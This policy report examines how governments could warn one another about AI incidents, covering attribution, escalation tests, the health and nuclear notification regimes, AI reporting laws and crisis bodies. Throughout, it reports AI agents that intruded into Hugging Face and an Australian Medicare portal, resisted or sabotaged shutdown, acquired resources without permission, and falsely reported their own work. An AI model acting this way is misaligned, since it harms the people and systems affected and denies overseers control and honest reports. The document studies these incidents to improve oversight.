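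Even honest accounts of an attack may not match at first. The Record notes that OpenAI's first public account said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had described an attack that began with a malicious dataset. The two companies were working together and had no reason to deceive each other. Rival governments could easily mistake such a mismatch for a lie.

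A hotline between rivals, including the planned US–China incident channel, therefore needs to carry evidence that the other side can check. One useful example is a list of the passwords and network addresses the agents are using. The victim can compare the list with its own records and block those passwords and addresses within minutes. A guilty state would be reluctant to send such a list because it would damage its own attack.

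Logs of the agents' actions are weaker evidence on their own, because whoever ordered an attack may also have accurate logs of it. To clear a government, the records would also have to show who instructed the agents and what they were told to do. In the OpenAI case, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records as outsiders. Rival governments might struggle to agree on an outside examiner they both trust.

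### NotPetya and the time attribution takes

RAND's players had their answer after a week, but governments have sometimes taken much longer to name a culprit in public. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to other countries. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and that the security firm ESET estimated 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

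Britain publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, about eight months after the attack, and the United States did the same hours later. Australia joined them the next day, after taking advice from its own intelligence agencies and consulting both allies (Australian Government, 2018).

According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, NotPetya was disguised as a criminal scheme, although its main purpose was disruption, and it also hit Russian businesses. Both facts would have made the attack hard to interpret in the first days. In an AI crisis, damage in China would likewise be weak evidence that the Chinese government was innocent. A state could also disguise an attack as the work of a runaway AI agent, an excuse that has become more believable since the incidents of 2026.

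Russia denied responsibility. TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) quotes the embassy in London as saying that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence". The British statement did leave out the evidence, giving only a conclusion and a level of confidence. It said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which the UK Foreign Office's later statement, *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, equates with a probability of at least 95%. Allies may accept such a judgement because they trust the agencies that made it. Rivals don't have that trust, so to persuade them an accuser would have to reveal some of its evidence, and perhaps how it was obtained.

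The eight months probably overstate how long it took to identify the culprit. Insurance Journal (2018) notes that many private security experts had already published the same conclusion. Governments also choose when to accuse, and Axios described the White House at the time as very reluctant to criticise Russia. But a conclusion that one government keeps to itself does not help others decide whether to join a response.

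Some of the work has become much faster since then. Hugging Face used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but another victim might have the same problem.

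This speed helped Hugging Face reconstruct what the agents had done, but not identify who was running them. Hugging Face learned that from OpenAI, which had the agents' records. If the developer had been in a rival country, the victim's government would have needed that country's help to get the records.

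## Which incidents should be reported abroad, and how fast?

A warning about an AI incident normally reaches a foreign government in two steps. The company that notices the incident tells its own government, and that government tells others. Treaties bind states, so a treaty on AI warnings would mainly govern the second step. But a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and in the incidents of 2026 the people who knew most about the agents worked for the organisations running them. Even if the United States had had a warning agreement with every other country in July, it would have had nothing to send until Hugging Face went to the police or OpenAI examined its own logs.

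Governments can also learn of incidents from victims or the press, but this is slow. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines the public databases that collect news of AI incidents. The most automated one, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes one to four days to process an event. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, appear weeks or months after the incident. Neither database receives structured reports from developers, and more than a third of recent incidents cannot be traced to a known developer.

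Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". A developer may see that its model has done something dangerous but not the resulting harm to people elsewhere, while the victims see the damage without knowing its cause. Because developers also have the least incentive to report, Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory.

### A test for international warnings

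Gomez and colleagues propose a test for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They first compared California's AI law SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the EU code of practice with rules from fields such as health, banking, aviation and nuclear safety. They then chose eight of 27 possible criteria, looking for ones that were relevant, had precedents and could be used with the information available early in an incident. They arranged the eight as a flowchart and tested it on ten documented incidents and variations of them.

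The flowchart has three possible outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, an alert shares information or offers support, and the remaining incidents need no international action. An assessor works through these questions in order:

1. Was an AI system among the causes? If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while investigators look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even military AI.
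3. Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's lack of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of them means immediate escalation.
4. Does the incident share a cause with others in the past 30 to 90 days? If so, the assessor adds up the harm from all of them.
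5. Has any type of harm reached "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries, or is it spreading across a border in a way that only action abroad can contain? Either means escalation.
7. Will permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other developers' systems may share? If so, send an alert.

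The third question allows a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of model weights meets all three conditions. Yet SB 53 makes such a theft reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would know about the theft on the first day but might never learn that it had led to an injury in another country.

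The framework deliberately excludes intent, because responders can rarely establish it at the beginning and do not need it to decide whether to warn others. RAND's players wanted very different responses depending on the culprit, but a government can send a warning days or weeks before it knows who was responsible.

The trigger for loss of control is too narrow, however, because it depends only on whether the developer has lost control. In the freight case, the Canadian developer can still cut the agent off unless the agent has copied the weights. The trigger might therefore not apply, even though the Dutch deployer has lost control of the agent and the developer doesn't know anything is wrong. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend walking through realistic incidents to find out who could observe what, and when. Doing this for the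 freight case would show that the duty to warn should start with the deployer.

### How the test performed

Under the framework, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to dismissal. The framework worked best on events with a clear beginning and a well-documented role for AI, such as a 2025 campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries.

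Incidents involving weapons were harder to assess. The test case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The framework excluded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused, a doctor, already knew some toxicology. That may be right, but a government that waits for confirmation of AI involvement could miss a case where a model helped someone make a weapon.

In the main loss-of-control case, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent then researched him and attacked him publicly. The case produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it would have been hard to know whom to warn or ask for help. One minor case is very little evidence about how the framework would handle a serious loss of control, and the paper appeared before the incidents of July 2026.

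The framework worked least well for manipulation and psychological harm. In January 2026, users of xAI's model Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues found that the images did not count as severe in any single category of the severity scale, which is designed for measurable damage such as deaths and financial losses. The case was still escalated because it had crossed borders, with investigations in 12 jurisdictions. Elsewhere they attribute the escalation to the combined severity of the images, so the paper's assessors seem to have applied the scale inconsistently.

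Some psychological harm has no starting point. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because people use ChatGPT in many countries, a rule that required reporting whenever harm crossed borders would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and reporting unusual increases. This is sensible, but it is closer to public health statistics than to an emergency warning.

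The paper is also inconsistent on military AI. Its second criterion excludes nothing, yet it dismissed reports of Israeli targeting systems because the systems were military. Governments would have to settle whether military systems count before adopting such a test, since these are the systems they are least likely to discuss with foreigners.

The test gives no firm answer for the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had begun to stop its agents by 20 July but did not shut down the last version until 29 July. A cautious assessor would say that OpenAI had no confirmed ability to shut the system down and escalate at once. A more confident assessor would continue to the sixth question and have to decide whether the involvement of machines in four unnamed regions meant that there was harm in two countries.

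### Warning signs before an incident

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, is more concerned with danger that builds up gradually. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list the behaviour that would worry them and then look for documented cases of it. The IST list has seven warning signs:

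- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable users
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training
- gradually becoming less safe or reliable after release

The freight agent showed at least one of these when it rented a second account, and arguably another when its backup copy survived the shutdown. Many of the documented cases come from laboratories. In one set of 100 trials by Palisade, for instance, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times. A result like that would probably not qualify for escalation under Gomez and colleagues' flowchart, because it harmed nobody. Governments might still want to know about it before a similar model goes on sale.

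IST combines the signs into six warning levels. At level 0 there are no documented cases, and at level 1 they occur only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in ordinary use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, at least three warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

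It is unclear whether level 4 requires all of those conditions or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three warning signs in a 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. If three signs are enough, this accident at a single company put the world at level 4, the second-highest. If all the conditions are required, the level cannot rise to 4 until harm is widespread, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be deployed at scale by then.

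They take no position on the current level, and no level carries a duty to notify anyone. The scale could help governments decide how closely to watch AI companies. It is less useful to an official who has just heard about a rogue agent and must decide whether to call another country, because the levels describe the overall situation rather than a particular event.

### Warning early or waiting for certainty

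An early trigger for reporting produces more false alarms than a late one but gives other countries more time to respond, and a late trigger may be useless. For example, if the number of copies of an AI agent doubled every three days, one copy would become two after three days and 32 after 15.

Whether a government should warn other countries about a single incident depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real crisis than to give a needless warning, which wastes money and time and causes embarrassment. Suppose that failing to warn about a real crisis would do 50 times as much harm as a needless warning. The government should then warn whenever the chance of a real crisis is above about 2%. The figure of 50 is invented, but the threshold will be low whenever a missed crisis is far worse than a false alarm.

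At a threshold of 2%, however, most warnings will be false alarms, and the officials who receive them may stop paying attention. Gomez and colleagues note that escalating on weak evidence can cause unnecessary alarm and reduce confidence in the process, but that delay may allow avoidable harm to spread.

When harm may be permanent, one proposal is to assume the worst plausible outcome at first and revise that assumption as evidence arrives. The reasoning comes from environmental economics: if a decision can't be undone and better information is on the way, it is worth accepting some loss to keep other options available. This favors warning early, because countries can withdraw an unnecessary warning but can't recover the weeks lost to a late one. But the worst plausible outcome of almost any incident involving a capable AI agent is terrible, so without a minimum standard of evidence, countries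 following this rule would escalate nearly every incident.

Staged reports are a more practical compromise. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, companies in important sectors send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The early warning can be short and uncertain because fuller reports will follow. Reports of AI incidents could work the same way. The first could list the addresses and passwords an agent is using, and later ones could explain what caused the incident and why the agent acted as it did.

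### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are the most developed system for warning other countries about an emergency. Gomez and colleagues use them as a model for parts of their own test. The regulations require each country to have an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time, and they set out the following steps:

1. Doctors, laboratories and local officials report an unusual event to the national authorities, who must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
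2. The authorities check whether the event involves smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new type of human influenza or SARS. Even one case of these diseases must be reported to the WHO.
3. For other events, they ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?
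4. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment.
5. The country continues to send information, and the WHO's director-general decides, with expert advice, whether to declare an international emergency.

The two time limits run one after the other, so a country has up to three days from receiving an urgent report to notifying the WHO. It does not have to confirm the cause first. It also does not have to be sure that the event is an international emergency, because someone else decides that later. Keeping that decision separate from the decision to notify makes it easier for countries to warn early.

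The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the four questions might work for AI. When OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, the answer to the first question was debatable, because the agents had broken into an important platform but there was no sign that they had injured anyone. The attack was certainly unusual, because nobody had ordered it, and there was a significant risk of spread, because the agents had already reached other services. For AI, the fourth question would be whether other countries might block the model or the services it had entered, and that was hard to predict.

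Two clear yes answers would have been enough. Under the same deadlines, the US government would have had until 22 July to assess the event and until 23 July to notify other countries, assuming that OpenAI told it immediately. OpenAI announced the event publicly on 21 July, within that limit. But a public announcement is a poor substitute for a direct message to officials who can check whether their own country's systems are affected.

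The result is much less clear for the earlier warning signs. A three-day deadline counted from the alert of 27 June would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. But OpenAI's staff saw no reason to stop the test, so they probably would not have called its effects serious or expected them to spread abroad. The questions can therefore speed up a warning only after someone has recognised the danger.

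The questions would also need some changes for AI. Most agents with internet access can reach other countries, and almost anything a new kind of system does may seem unusual, so two yeses would be too easy to get. Gomez and colleagues' sixth criterion, whether containing the incident requires action in another country, is a stricter version of the question about spread. A freight agent with copies in Ireland and Singapore would meet this criterion, but an agent that sent a few strange emails abroad and stopped when told to would not.

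### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

The nuclear warning system exists because the Soviet government did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 at the power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat the following afternoon. Other countries had still received no warning on the morning of 28 April, when monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes.

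The Swedes first suspected a leak at their own plant. When they found none, they worked out from the wind and other measurements that the material was coming from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials at first said they knew of no accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a brief statement that acknowledged the accident but gave almost no useful details. By then the radioactive cloud had spread over several countries, whose governments had lost time they could have used to warn people to avoid contaminated food and milk.

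Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It works as follows:

1. A state learns of an accident at a nuclear facility under its control, or in another activity the convention covers.
2. It asks whether radioactive material has been released, or is likely to be, and whether the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country.
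3. If so, it must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also inform the IAEA itself. The message gives the time, place and nature of the accident.
4. It then provides further information that could help others limit the damage, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures.
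5. It answers requests for more details and updates its information as the situation develops.

The duty to report depends on whether the accident could affect other countries, not on how bad it is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear accidents, which came later, helps governments explain an accident to the public but has no bearing on whether they must report it. An AI agreement could also keep the duty to report separate from any severity rating, so that officials would not have to argue about whether an incident was "severe" before warning other countries.

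The convention sets no deadline in hours, so states can disagree about what "forthwith" means. It does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may choose to. If a state tried to hide an accident, its neighbours' radiation monitors would probably still detect a large release.

AI has no real equivalent of those monitors. Victims can sometimes raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did, but they see only what happens on their own systems, and some notice nothing. A rule for AI therefore has to rely more on reports from companies than the nuclear system does on reports from power stations.

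### What AI companies have to report

Several governments have introduced reporting requirements that could be the first step in alerting other countries. The requirements differ in who must report and what counts as an incident, and the deadlines range from hours to weeks.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline | Duty to tell foreign governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
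| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | No |
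| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed the voluntary code and whose models pose systemic risks | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other serious harm | Not outside the EU |
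| China, rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Operators of networks in China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of seriousness | The regional internet regulator for most operators; sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No |

Apart from sharing within the EU, none of these rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government. California's law allows state officials to pass reports to the federal government but does not require them to. Even after a company in San Francisco has met its legal duty to report, a warning to a government in Asia could therefore depend on state officials choosing to tell the federal government and the federal government choosing to pass the information on.

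The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply to the operator of the affected network, which is usually the victim. In a case like the July attack, a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would have to report within hours of finding the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The developer would have to report under these rules only if it also operated an affected network. American and European rules instead require the developer to report what its model did. A country needs both kinds of rule to get reports from both the victim and the developer.

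The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries and fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would have been reportable only if the agents' attempts to get around OpenAI's controls fitted the fourth category, and a legal dispute over whether they did could outlast the 15-day reporting deadline.

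The EU code is better suited to such a case because it names cyberattacks. If OpenAI had reason to suspect on 20 July that its models had caused a serious breach, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The code is weaker on near misses, which companies may have to mention only in updates every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved, or in a final report up to 60 days after it ends. Both the EU rules and SB 53 also treat incidents one at a time, with no formal way to recognise a series of small ones with the same cause. By contrast, EU rules for banks require them to check every month for related incidents over the previous six months.

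### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The 84 days consist of the time OpenAI took to discover the incident and the time it then took to give a warning. If it found out on 1 August, discovery took 44 days and the warning another 40. If it found out on 31 August, discovery took 74 days and the warning another 10. The table applies each clock to both dates, assuming the rules covered the incident. The last column addresses whether they did.

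| Clock, counted from discovery | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention: "forthwith" | At once | At once | No, it covers only nuclear accidents |
| China: 4 hours | Within 4 hours | Within 4 hours | No, the portal was not a network in China |
| New York: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, the law was not yet in force |
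| Health regulations: 48 hours plus 24 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, they cover only public health |
| EU code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | Possibly, but the report would have gone to the EU |
| California: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not, unless the access led to death or injury or involved deceiving OpenAI |

OpenAI learned of the access in August, so the warning of 10 September came at least ten days later and would have missed any shorter deadline. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later. That limit covers only the report to the state's own emergency office. If OpenAI had taken all 15 days and the US government had then taken the three days that the health regulations allow, Australia could have waited 18 days without anyone missing a deadline.

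No reporting deadline would have shortened the first delay, because even a warning sent on the day of discovery would have reached Australia at least 44 days after the agent gained access. To shorten it, a rule would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and regularly search those records for signs of intrusion. Anthropic's review of its test runs shows that a developer can search its records on a large scale, although the earliest intrusion it found was already about three months old.

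OpenAI warned Australia directly, which was probably faster than going through Washington. It would make sense to require direct warnings whenever a developer knows which country is affected. The developer should tell its home government at the same time. Australian officials could check only their own systems, while the US government could ask OpenAI where else the agent had been and warn those countries.

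## How would partner governments work together in an AI crisis?

Partner governments share intelligence and security commitments, so a warning from one should reach another quickly and meet with little suspicion. They already have many bodies that could carry such a warning, but states set these up to fight hackers, catch criminals, compare test methods or prepare summits. None is specifically responsible for dealing with an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

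In the freight case, suppose a Dutch official learns on Monday afternoon that a copy of the agent is running on rented machines in Singapore, where it is already evening. She wants the machines switched off that night and the Canadian developer's records by morning. How much help she gets depends on whether anyone has a duty to share information with her, whether anyone is on call, and whether anyone can examine the model.

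### The network of AI institutes

Partner governments might start with the government institutes that test advanced AI models. The institutes' international network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

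The new name fits what the members do. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their July meeting in Seoul, which took place as they completed their first guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and recording test runs. Neither the 2025 announcement nor AISI's account mentions a role in a crisis or staff on call. The founding mission statement, which the Canadian ministry ISED published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, commits members only to sharing relevant research results "as appropriate".

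Some institutes do have access to the models. AISI helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, and in July it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their cyber filters. Its staff could therefore tell the Dutch official how a model tends to behave when something blocks its way, which few other public bodies would know. They could do so within hours if they were at work and the developer did not object, but the network gives her no right to an answer.

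### Cyber emergency teams and the EU

Most countries also have a national cyber emergency team, usually called a computer security incident response team. These teams know the network operators and cloud providers in their own countries, and many have someone on duty day and night. Within an hour or so, they can circulate the addresses an agent is using and the passwords it has stolen. They have no special access to AI models, but they can start without it because blocking an address works against a person or an agent.

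Outside the EU, cooperation between the teams is mostly voluntary and depends on trust built over years. Chatham House cites the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack as a case where direct channels between technical experts were useful because they could work outside normal diplomacy.

Inside the EU, the NIS2 directive requires national teams to be available at all times. If a significant incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states without undue delay. A separate network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage large cyber crises. Above it, the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response brings governments and EU institutions together for political decisions. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, though a formal legal demand is unlikely to produce results within hours.

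The Dutch official therefore has a fairly strong claim on her Irish colleagues, but none of these rules binds Singapore. She could ask the police to use the 24-hour contact points under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) notes that only the convention's parties can use this network, and only for certain kinds of law enforcement cooperation. The police may also be unsure there is a crime to investigate if nobody ordered the agent to copy itself.

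### The G7, the Five Eyes and the UN directory

The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies can put ministers or leaders on a call within hours, but it has no permanent secretariat or duty desk. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 and discussed how to share information and report quickly when a cyberattack involves advanced AI. They agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (Jiji Press, 2026). A G7 call would be most useful for a decision that needs political weight, such as a joint request to a company to shut down a popular model.

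The Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States has far more experience of sharing secret information quickly. Its intelligence agencies work around the clock, and its members have begun to treat AI as part of their work. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) describes their June 2026 call to action for organisations facing AI threats as rare. In October, Britain and Canada, which both belong to the network of AI institutes, renewed a partnership between their own institutes. The announcement mentions sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", regular exchanges on emerging risks and possible exchanges of staff (St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*, 2026).

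The Five Eyes alliance grew out of a 1946 agreement under which Britain and the United States share intelligence on foreign communications by default. The agreement does not oblige the US government to hand over an American company's logs. Australia is a member of the alliance, but it learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI.

The United Nations has kept a directory of cyber contact points since 2024. States may nominate a diplomatic and a technical contact, and the UN periodically checks whether the contacts reply. The directory helps a government find the right person in a country with which it has few other links, but it does not oblige that person to respond.

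| Body | Duty to share incident information | Staff on call | Access to the models | What it could do within hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | No | None announced | Some members, by agreement with developers | Explain how a model behaves |
| National cyber emergency teams | Mostly voluntary outside the EU | Often | No | Circulate and block addresses and passwords |
| EU crisis structures | Yes, between affected member states where appropriate | Yes, in the national teams | The AI Office can demand it through a formal procedure | Warn member states and convene officials |
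| G7 | No | No | No | Arrange a call between ministers or leaders |
| Five Eyes | For some intelligence, but not for companies' incident reports | Yes, in the agencies | No published arrangement | Send a secret warning |
| UN directory | No | Depends on the country | No | Identify whom to contact |

None of the bodies in the table combines a duty to share information, staff on call and ready access to the models. The Dutch official would have to call the cyber emergency team in Singapore about the machines and an AI institute about the model, while her ministry approached the developer. She would also have to put the answers together herself.

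### A network that answers within two days

Just Security proposes to close this gap with a standing Rapid Response Network of AI institutes. Members would be bound to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. The founding members would be Britain, Canada, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, the United States and China. China is a rival of several of the others, and neither China nor India belongs to the existing network.

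Large economies would also sign notification agreements with one another. Once a regulator in one country identified a serious harm, its counterparts would be legally obliged to respond as far as their own laws allowed. The agreements would not need a new treaty organisation, and governments could activate them within months, according to Just Security.

Its evidence is the case of xAI's Grok, which generated sexualised images. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the model, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents. xAI responded by blocking the images only where they were illegal.

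But the Grok case is a weak argument for faster data exchange, because the images were public and governments knew about them within days. They lacked the power to stop xAI outside their own territory, so the obligation to respond would have mattered more than the 48-hour deadline. Just Security suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage under its existing laws, but doesn't specify one. A modest version might require a country to name a responsible official within hours, preserve the evidence and report what its companies have found.

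The deadline makes more sense for a hidden incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. Even there it might be too slow, because the agents spread through the platform in under 13 hours. A short first message would have to go out much sooner.

The network's running costs would be small by government standards, though Just Security gives no estimate. A week has 168 hours, and one employee covers about 34 of them after holidays, illness and training, so keeping one seat occupied at all times takes five people, and two seats take ten. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, a member with two seats would pay $2 million a year, and all eight members together would pay $16 million. Secure communications would add to the cost.

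This would be politically harder, because all eight members would have to accept a binding duty, and the United States and China would have to accept it towards each other. Each member would also need information to send. The United States still had no national standards for reporting AI incidents in November 2026, when CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that officials were discussing progress on them. The American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month.

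### Agreements written in advance

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments draft agreements now and sign them when a crisis makes them willing. Its model is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States led the drafting years before there was enough political support, so states could adopt the amendment fairly quickly when that support came in 2016.

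According to Chatham House, such a draft must meet three conditions. Governments must settle its scope, main obligations and wording beforehand, and agree in general terms how to handle breaches. It must consist of separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit the crisis. And governments must be ready to carry it out through existing enforcement bodies.

Drafting the agreement requires little more than the time of lawyers and diplomats. Governments still have to agree on the core obligations, but they can postpone the hardest arguments, about enforcement and who pays, until they decide whether to bring the agreement into force. This makes it easier to start, but they may then have to settle those arguments in the middle of the emergency. Some protocols would not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend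 its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes.

Chatham House also wants stronger links between technical experts and decision-makers. It would give the AI institutes a formal role in crises and place some of their staff close to political leaders. Companies would expand their emergency channels to governments. Allied countries' institutes would form rapid-response teams to diagnose a threat and help coordinate the response, much as the World Health Organization brings together medical experts from different countries during an outbreak. The teams could begin among countries that already share intelligence, and the institutes' network could host them.

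These teams are probably the most useful part of the plan for an uncontrolled agent, and the easiest to start. A few allies could set them up without waiting for China or a treaty. The teams would need money, security clearances, permission from developers to examine models, and a change in the network's mandate. Changing the mandate would reverse a recent decision by the network's members, who chose to concentrate on measurement three months before Chatham House called for the network to take on a crisis role in March 2026.

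An earlier set of ideas came from a closed session on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. The 36 experts at the session came from 12 countries and included people from AI companies and government institutes. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the summary by the organiser, The Future Society, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". It presents its recommendations as ideas with notable support and does not claim consensus on them.

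The participants discussed national databases of AI incidents, shared international ones and legal duties to monitor AI systems after release. Parliaments would have to pass laws requiring reporting, companies would bear much of the cost of monitoring, and governments would have to agree on what to put in a shared database. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* sensibly suggests that each entry record the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the effects and how the operator contained the agent. A shared database would help partners recognise when several small incidents have the same cause. It would be little help to the Dutch official on Monday night unless someone had already recorded a similar agent.

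### Before the crisis or because of it?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will accept binding rules in normal times. The United States has little reason to restrict its own industry through an international agreement, and China cannot accept inspectors who want access to its companies' model weights and training. Middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, worry about losing access to the technology. A crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and making it riskier for any government to block an agreement. The paper's examples include the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis.

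Just Security argues that governments should build basic mechanisms for working together before harder cases arrive. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking to each other before anything goes wrong.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much governments will sign before a crisis. Just Security thinks binding duties are possible within months, while Chatham House expects little more than drafts, networks and voluntary exchanges until a disaster happens. But Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting for one. They say that rules made after a crisis work best when they can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

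Past crises partly support Chatham House's argument. States adopted the convention on nuclear warnings just five months after Chernobyl, and the negotiators could build on non-binding guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The Kigali Amendment is a weaker example, because it shows the value of a finished draft but no sudden crisis brought it into force. The paper's choice of cases also favours its argument, since crises that produced no lasting rules are easy to overlook, though it does include COVID-19 as a warning about a disjointed response.

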